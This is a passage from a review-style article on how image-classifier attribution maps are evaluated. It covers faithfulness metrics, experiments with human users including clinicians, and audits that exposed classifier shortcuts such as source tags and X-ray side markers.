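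However, the averaged versions also use the size of the gradients, whereas the class-specific versions discard negative values, and this may account for some of the change. The study also gives two values for another method, GMAR, under attention masking (0.412 and 0.445), so the smaller differences it reports need some caution.

### Why the scores disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability measures from psychological testing. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a single network. To see whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image, they computed Krippendorff's alpha:

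$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The values for the four attribution methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, so a method that scores best on average may still give a poor map for a particular image.

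The averages were unstable too. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector probably does well because it ranks smooth areas lowest, and painting over a smooth area with one colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one small network can show that such metrics may be unreliable, but not how often they are.

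*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps largely determine both deletion and insertion scores. Deletion therefore mostly tests images close to the original, and insertion mostly tests images close to the baseline. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion.

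Even with perfect measurements, two tests can disagree because they check different claims. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four features that scores 20 when all are present. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure how far this score falls. Sufficiency keeps only the marked features, so a small fall is good, while comprehensiveness removes them, so a large fall is good.

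| Marked features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Sufficiency favours features 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness favours 3 and 4. Both results are accurate, because keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the model's score better, but removing 3 and 4 lowers it more. The two criteria correspond to single points on the insertion and deletion curves, so insertion and deletion scores can conflict in the same way.

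A third criterion in their example is how well the attributions predict the effect of removing one feature at a time. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. A map that assigns exactly these values to the features is perfect by this criterion, but its top pair, features 1 and 2, does worse than both pairs in the table on sufficiency and on comprehensiveness.

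Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified, and that the purpose of an explanation should determine the criterion. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on a marked region needs a deletion test, while one asking whether the region alone would support the diagnosis needs an insertion test. This explains some of the disagreement, but it hardly explains why a different method scores best when the fill changes from average to random colours, since the choice of fill has nothing to do with what a reader wants to learn from a heatmap.

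### Methods built to pass the test

When a score is used to rank explanation methods, designers can optimise for it, as AHA's designers did. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* goes further and trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score better. That may produce a classifier that is easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain the original one.

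A high score is weaker evidence after such training, because a module can earn it without finding the image features the classifier normally uses. For example, Fong and Vedaldi found a mask with swirls along a cup's rim, and a mask like that would score highly on a deletion test.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* searches for masks whose visible pixels are sufficient, so its good results on a sufficiency test are expected. It also reports ROAD results for removing the highest-ranked pixels first. This check is more independent because the search did not optimise for that removal order or for ROAD's way of filling in the removed pixels. It is still only partly independent, since a solid, well-placed mask tends to do well on both tests.

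## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An attribution map can do well on a pixel-removal test and still be of no use to the person reading it. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared maps' automatic scores with how much the maps helped people at a task, and found that the scores predicted usefulness poorly. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and reached the same conclusion.

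Some researchers ask participants how much they like an explanation or trust the classifier. Others ask them to predict the classifier's output, notice its mistakes, or make a decision with its help.

A little arithmetic shows why trust can't replace the other measures. Suppose a classifier is right with probability $a$. A person accepts its answer with probability $p$ when it is right and $q$ when it is wrong. The person then judges the classifier correctly with probability

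$$ap+(1-a)(1-q)$$

If an explanation only makes the person more trusting, so that $p$ and $q$ both rise by $\delta$, this probability changes by $\delta(2a-1)$. If $\delta$ is 10 percentage points and the classifier is right 80% of the time, the probability rises by 6 points, although the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It stays the same if the classifier is right half the time, and falls by 4 points if the classifier is right 30% of the time. An explanation has to widen the gap between $p$ and $q$ to help someone catch mistakes.

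### Ratings without a task

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) collected ratings from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. For each of 20 images, half clothing and half CIFAR-10 objects, the students saw plain gradient maps from three classifiers. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the classifier. The third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths a feature map. The students rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

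| Classifier | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave their highest trust ratings to the smoothed classifier, which makes about twice as many mistakes as the one they trusted least. Some of that trust may be deserved, since the smoothed classifier correctly classified 53.9% of CIFAR-10 images altered to fool it, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary one. Its gradient maps also did slightly better on the ROAD test. But the students could not have known either fact. They complained that the ordinary maps were "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better, so they were judging how plausible the maps looked.

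Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with nearly 1,000 participants for *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations. Participants preferred a model with explanations and said they would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. Choosing the less accurate model is worthwhile only if its explanations help people catch at least as many mistakes as it adds.

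### Recognising what a heatmap shows

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, their module that attributes the score to shapes, with a task as well as a preference question. They showed 43 people 20 ImageNet photographs each, masking everything except the area that a heatmap ranked highest. Participants chose the object from four names or answered "not sure". The visible area had the same size for every method, so none could do well by showing more. Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and heatmaps from four methods, and picked the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. The study gives preference figures for three of the methods:

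| Heatmap | Named the object correctly | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT, which uses a tree of regions | 85.6% | 24.6% |

People preferred MorphoSHAP four times as often as Grad-CAM but did no better with it. Grad-CAM's 2-point lead could easily be chance, since 976 trials across four methods is only about 244 each. The total is also puzzling, because 43 people with 20 images each could complete only 860 trials. Differences in decision time were not statistically significant.

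Prabhakaran and colleagues call the task forward simulation, the usual term for predicting a model's output, but participants had to name the object in the photograph. If a classifier recognised trains by their tracks, a faithful map would score poorly because it would show participants only the tracks.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) asked people what a heatmap was about. They studied models that compare images with text, such as CLIP, for which a user can request a heatmap of any word. Such heatmaps often mark an object that the word does not describe. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, the map for "sheep" may highlight the animals. The researchers attribute this to the model representing related words with similar lists of numbers. Before computing the map, they remove from the list for "sheep" whatever it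 shares with the lists for a set of other words.

Two hundred people from 21 countries each viewed 31 heatmaps, one of which was an attention check. Each photograph contained at least two kinds of object. Without knowing which word the heatmap was for, participants said whether it pointed to the first object, the second or neither, and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the heatmap helped them understand it. The 1,500 heatmaps came from five methods, with and without the remedy, and four people saw each one.

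The remedy improved accuracy, confidence and the final rating, and the choice of heatmap method also had a large effect on all three. One reason the ratings moved in the same direction as performance may be that participants gave the final rating after finding out whether the heatmap had misled them, which the 65 students never found out.

Even so, the correct answer in this experiment was the word the researchers had typed in. If the horse raises the model's score for "sheep", a map that marks the horse is faithful, and removing the mark hides the horse's effect. Bilgiç and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests, scoring the images with the unaltered word, and the results mostly improved, though often only slightly. This is some evidence that the clearer maps are no less faithful, at least for objects that are in the picture.

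Explanations also need to be understood quickly if people will only glance at them. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) showed pictures explaining a classifier of facial expressions for between 33 and 500 milliseconds. After each of 72 displays, 176 participants named the expression and the facial movements they had seen, such as a raised eyebrow. Grad-CAM heatmaps shown without the photograph were the worst at conveying either. Using the heatmap to mask the photograph, so that the important parts of the face stayed visible, helped considerably. In displays longer than 33 milliseconds, line sketches built around the relevant movements conveyed those movements better than any other explanation tested.

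However, when the images were shown for longer, the plain photograph conveyed the classifier's answer best, even though it contains no explanation. Participants could recognise a happy face for themselves, and the classifier's answer was usually the same. The sketches had a similar advantage, because the module adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues describe this as rationalising the prediction. They didn't test whether the sketches help people to find errors.

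A heatmap can also mislead by accident. In interviews, ten people without medical training looked at skin lesions, some partly masked by a heatmap. One participant mistook the uneven grey of the mask for uneven colour in the lesion, which is a warning sign of melanoma.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations made of named or grouped visual concepts, such as a yellow beak. Fifty-eight people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class. They were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx, 58.47% with ACE, which groups image pieces by their activations, and 34.32% with MCD. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

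A high score means a concept is coherent enough for a stranger to recognise in a new picture. That is an achievement, because it can be hard to say what a channel's prototypes have in common. But the score doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept, since a person could match beaks perfectly even if the classifier ignored them. The study also had no group that saw ordinary heatmaps, so it can't show whether concepts work better.

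### Predicting what the classifier will do

The best-known experiment in this field is a small one from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of huskies and wolves. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to classify any photograph with snow in it as a wolf.

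"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as "wolf" or "husky". Eight predictions were right. The other two were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

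| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In this experiment the explanations succeeded by lowering trust, whereas in the study of the 65 students higher trust counted as an improvement. A trust rating can be interpreted only if one knows whether the classifier deserves trust. The counts also show that a person can understand a classifier's problem and still trust it. After seeing the explanations, three students still trusted the classifier but only two failed to mention snow, so at least one of the three had noticed the problem.

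The experiment's design made the shortcut easier to discover than it would usually be. The students knew enough about machine learning to suspect a shortcut, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. Twelve of them suspected the right one before they saw any explanation. The students also looked at the photographs twice, and there was no comparison group that did so without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from the second look. Still, a rise from 12 students to 25 is hard to attribute to the second look alone.

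Colin and colleagues turned this into a much stricter test, with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images together with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without any maps. To do well, they had to have learned a rule that carried over. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations:

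$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

A utility above 1 means that people learned something about the classifier from the maps. For example, if people correctly predict 60% of its outputs without maps and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25.

The test used three situations. The first was again a husky-and-wolf classifier with a background shortcut, and the second was a leaf classifier whose strategy was unfamiliar to most participants. Some kinds of map helped in both, though by very different amounts. The third used ImageNet photographs chosen to show where a classifier fails, and none of the methods helped there.

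The difference makes sense because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image affected the classifier's answer. For the husky and the wolf, that is enough to reveal that the classifier uses the ground and not the animal. When a classifier confuses two similar animals, the maps for right and wrong answers may both cover the animal's face, and the viewer still doesn't know what in the face led to each answer.

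Explanations failed with less obvious shortcuts in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, which is also a reason for caution about the famous LIME result. The shortcut there was snow, which is easy to notice because it covers a large area, has a familiar name and lies outside the animal.

### Noticing mistakes

People who use a classifier often need only to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Nguyen and colleagues studied this decision with 320 lay people and 11 experts. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and some form of help, and then accepted or rejected the label. The help could be a heatmap, such as one from Grad-CAM, or the most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

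On ordinary ImageNet photographs, heatmaps helped people no more than similar photographs did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. Most lay people don't know how a Norfolk terrier differs from a Norwich terrier. A heatmap over the dog's head doesn't teach them the difference, but it shows that the classifier relied on the dog, which people can easily take as a sign that the predicted breed is correct.

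In the HIVE experiments, people tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. This happened with Grad-CAM and with three kinds of explanation from models designed to be interpretable, including ProtoPNet. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues describe this tendency as confirmation bias.

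In the second task, participants saw explanations for four different answers side by side and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations contained some information about which answer was right. Showing the alternatives made the task fairer, because someone who sees only the predicted class's map can't know whether another class's map looks just as good, as happens in Rudin's husky example.

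These explanations made wrong answers look right, which is compatible with the husky-and-wolf experiment, where explanations exposed a bad classifier. The husky-and-wolf map marked something that obviously had nothing to do with wolves, so the fault was easy to see. When a classifier gets the breed or species wrong, its map usually still marks the animal, so the map looks plausible even though the prediction is wrong. Heatmaps are therefore most useful for finding mistakes caused by relying on the wrong part of the image.

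### Examples instead of heatmaps

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, similar photographs compared well with heatmaps, perhaps because they give viewers knowledge they lack. Someone who has never seen a breed can compare the dog in the image with three dogs of that breed, and doubt the label if they look different. But this checks the classifier's answer against the training data, and it would work equally well however the classifier had reached that answer.

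Examples can also make a network's mistakes seem less wrong. In *Play MNIST for Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits, some of them wrong, with or without the training images that the network treated as most similar. They rated the wrong classifications as more correct when they saw these images. For example, if a network reads a sloppy 4 as a 9 and shows several 9s that look much like it, the error seems more reasonable.

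Whether that is a failure depends on what the person needs. An engineer deciding how to improve the network may be right to see the error as understandable, since the digit is ambiguous, but a bank clerk checking a cheque needs to know that it is a 4. People also trusted the network less once it got more than about 4% of the digits wrong, whether or not they saw the examples. A later paper, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers Using Post-Hoc Explanations-by-Example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), extended this work to three studies with error rates from 3% to 60%.

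Highlighting the parts of the examples that match the photograph seems to help. Kenny, Delaney and Keane used ambiguous ImageNet photographs to test their module, which links regions of a photograph to regions of training images. People's sense of whether a classification was correct became better calibrated when the matching parts were highlighted, but not when they saw whole examples without highlighting.

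Kim and colleagues asked people to judge how similar a prototype was to the matching part of a photograph. People's judgements often differed from the model's similarity scores, so a reader who has to guess what the two patches share may well guess wrong.

Edited images may avoid some of this, because they show what would change the classifier's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a randomised experiment with 118 people as the most rigorous study it found. One group saw edited images, and the other two saw heatmaps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The edited images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, none of the participants were medical experts, and trust and satisfaction were measured by participants' ratings.

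### Clinicians making diagnoses

The same review rates only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covers, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and understandability but were not asked to make diagnoses with them.

Another study had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the second amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The heatmap always came last, so even that gain could be due to the surgeons having more time to think.

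Experiments that include only correct advice can't distinguish useful explanations from persuasive ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested clinicians with a mock-up of an AI system that gave only correct advice. In the formula above, $a$ is 1, so anything that makes clinicians more willing to agree will improve their accuracy. The paper lists this as a limitation and recommends testing different kinds of AI error next.

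Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included wrong AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and 457 of them completed at least one case. Each case presented the symptoms, test results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

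The experiment went as follows:

1. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%.
2. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps over the X-ray.
3. Each clinician then assessed six more cases. In three, the predictions came from a standard model. In the other three, they came from a model with a deliberate bias.
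4. A ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical trusted colleague.

The biased models followed crude rules. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, another predicted heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third predicted COPD if the X-ray was blurred. Their heatmaps marked regions with no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive reader had a chance to notice that something was wrong. This table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

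| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The clinicians relied on the biased models enough to be much less accurate than they had been alone, and the heatmaps didn't restore their accuracy. With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the loss, and the experiment rules out only that they prevented nearly all of it.

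The heatmaps also did not clearly worsen over-reliance, although the HIVE results might have led one to expect that. If heatmaps had simply made clinicians more trusting, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further. Instead, estimated accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both kinds of model, though each difference is small enough to be chance.

Without heatmaps, bad advice worsened clinicians' performance about four times as much as good advice improved it. By these estimates, clinicians would do no better with the predictions than working alone if about one in five predictions came from a biased model. With heatmaps, the figure would be about one in three, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that heatmaps give an advantage.

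Two features of the study may have made the heatmaps less useful. About two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could have systematic biases of this kind, so they had little reason to look for one. They also saw only three biased predictions each, mixed with sound ones, while the students in the husky-and-wolf experiment saw ten predictions from a single bad classifier. Unlike the students, who were asked about the classifier, clinicians have to answer a question about the patient, so a misplaced heatmap helps them only if they stop to consider why the model relied on that part of the image.

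## Audits of classifiers built for real tasks

The clinicians in the JAMA experiment saw each heatmap while diagnosing a patient. An auditor examines the classifier itself and has time to look through hundreds of maps, form a suspicion and test it.

### A tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, audited two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across an image. Both were very accurate, including on horses.

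For the deep network, maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the maps of some photographs mostly marked the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The problem could not show up in test accuracy because the test photographs came from the same collection.

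Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell considerably, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and this evidence doesn't depend on LRP, some versions of which give nearly the same map for every class.

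People had first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. The researchers therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge whether there are well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

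In its simplest form, spectral clustering uses the matrix $L=D-W$. $W$ contains the similarity of each pair of maps, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each map's total similarity to the others. $L$ has one eigenvalue at or near zero for each well-separated group. Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0.05 between groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.3 and 3.15 (four times). The jump from 0.3 to 3.15 after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

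SpRAy found four groups among the horse photographs. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other things associated with riding. The maps in the remaining two groups highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. A single shortcut can therefore form two groups if its position varies, and a person still has to work out what each group means.

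SpRAy itself revealed that the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses, was influenced by padding in aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the edges of other photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People had earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing the influence of the padding.

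### COVID-19 models and the edges of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

The first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The networks did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist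 had noted signs of COVID-19, so mild cases that leave no trace on an X-ray could not explain it.

The drop indicates that the networks had learned something that did not carry over to other hospitals. To find out what it was, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters that label the left and right sides of the body, arrows, the image edges and the diaphragm.

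The researchers wrote that they chose this method partly because it provably marks important pixels and no unimportant ones. That claim is stronger than the mathematics supports, given the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The method also multiplies gradients by the difference from the baseline, so lettering in an unusual style might stand out whether or not the network relied on it.

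A second module, a pair of image generators, learned to make COVID-19-negative X-rays resemble COVID-19-positive ones, and vice versa. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, as hoped, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. They were trained on the two sets of X-rays, not on the classifiers, so their edits show how the sets differ. When DeGrave and colleagues ran the edited images through the classifiers, the predictions reliably switched to the other class. This shows that the edits together affected the predictions, but not which individual edits did.

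To isolate the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| X-ray | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random swaps with a larger effect in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative, with the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |

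The counts follow from the reported p-values. A rise of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the markers can have an enormous effect, but not how large the effect usually is. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive set, also raised the predicted odds.

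Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Patients' positioning also differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data, so a network could use it to classify them correctly. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible because half of the performance had already disappeared and positioning probably explained some of the rest, but they did not measure how much it explained.

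Some shortcuts in such data would be nearly invisible on any heatmap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested datasets directly, using networks that each respond to one property of an image. In COVIDx, an early public collection, sharpness and contrast alone helped to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. Three collections curated by medical professionals lacked both shortcuts. One of the three supplied the Spanish positive images that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negative ones from elsewhere, so a collection without these shortcuts can still become part of a confounded dataset.

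### Edited skin lesions

Texture and colour are also hard to show on a heatmap in dermatology. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave, Lee and others used generated images instead. For each classifier, a generator produced versions of a skin photograph that the classifier rated more or less likely to show a malignant lesion, and dermatologists described how the versions differed. The classifiers responded to the lesion's pigmentation, which dermatologists use too, but some also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

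The dermatologists named visible changes in images that were already known to alter the classifier's score, whereas a doctor shown a heatmap judges whether it looks sensible. As with StylEx, a change they named may be a side effect of the one that affected the score. Changing only the colour balance of an original photograph would test that feature on its own.

### Maps scored against radiologists' outlines

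Another kind of audit compares maps with experts' judgement. In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to show how well radiologists agree.

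There are two common ways to score a map against an outline. A hit means that the brightest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union first cuts the heatmap off at some threshold to get a region $A$, and compares it with the outlined region $B$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the outline of the finding contains 100 pixels. A region of 400 pixels that covers all of it scores 100/400, or 0.25. A region of 100 pixels that covers only half of it scores higher, at 50/150, or 0.33.

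*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but that all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The gap was especially large for small findings, a weakness that *XBench* (2025) also notes. In an announcement reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, Rajpurkar warned against relying on saliency maps to confirm a model's decision about an individual patient.

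Saliency maps for newer classifiers still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two networks on 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

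Overlap with an expert's outline measures how plausible a map is rather than how faithful it is, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would mark the tube and could miss the outline completely, while a map that covered the collapsed area would score well and hide the fault.

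A heatmap that misses the target region is equally ambiguous. The classifier may have used evidence elsewhere in the image, or the 10 × 10 grid may have put the evidence in the wrong place, since each activation depends on pixels outside its own block. A poor gradient estimate cannot be the cause with DenseNet-121, because the logit can be divided exactly among the positions of the last feature map, and Grad-CAM shows the positive part of that division.

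The confusion also appears in commercial documents. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, uses the hit rate as a "fidelity score" and reports 90.2% on chest X-rays. It describes the score as a check on whether the model attended to the area it "should have considered", which is a separate question from what the model did consider.

Plausible-looking maps can score poorly on a test that restores pixels. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM produced well-focused heatmaps of chest X-rays but scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random mask. A variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. The paper concludes that this test should be used with caution. That is reasonable because such scores depend heavily on how the missing pixels are filled in, but the maps' focused appearance is not evidence that the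 test was wrong.

### Do wrong answers have worse maps?

Doctors might still treat an implausible map as a warning sign if maps tended to look worse when the classifier was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so the test included many errors.

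A false alarm has no lesion to compare the map with. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. The table shows how often a correct flag from DenseNet-121 ranked above a wrong one by this measure, and by the classifier's own confidence. Guessing would give 0.5:

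| Ranked by | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps did not help identify errors at the first two sites. In Hanoi they did, but they were less informative than the classifier's confidence. Adding the map score to an error detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than about 0.01, and made it worse by 0.023 in Hanoi. The detector had learned to treat well-concentrated maps as a sign of error because they went with slightly more errors at the training hospital, but in Hanoi they went with fewer.

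In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

How strongly a map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure of plausibility, because a map that marks the wrong part of the lung still scores well. A radiologist would notice some of the errors this measure misses. But a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the lungs that resembles disease, and a map that marks it will look reasonable to a radiologist too.

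### When radiologists and overlap scores disagree

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad also asked radiologists to judge the maps, in a study accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026. They tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, so the results may not carry over to classifiers. The New Indian Express reports that MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the regions radiologists had marked, but that two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps higher.

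The researchers suggest that a radiologist may prefer a broader heatmap because it shows the area around an abnormality, which may help in judging its extent. Overlap scores penalise broader heatmaps, as the 400-pixel example shows. Both rankings concern plausibility, and neither indicates which model's maps more accurately reflect its computation.

According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the study also found that high overlap scores can be misleading. In typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than simple templates made by averaging where each disease usually appears. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding from the image itself only in unusual cases. A template for an enlarged heart will be right for almost everyone, because the heart hardly changes place. Chapagai and colleagues' results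 fit this pattern. DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi.

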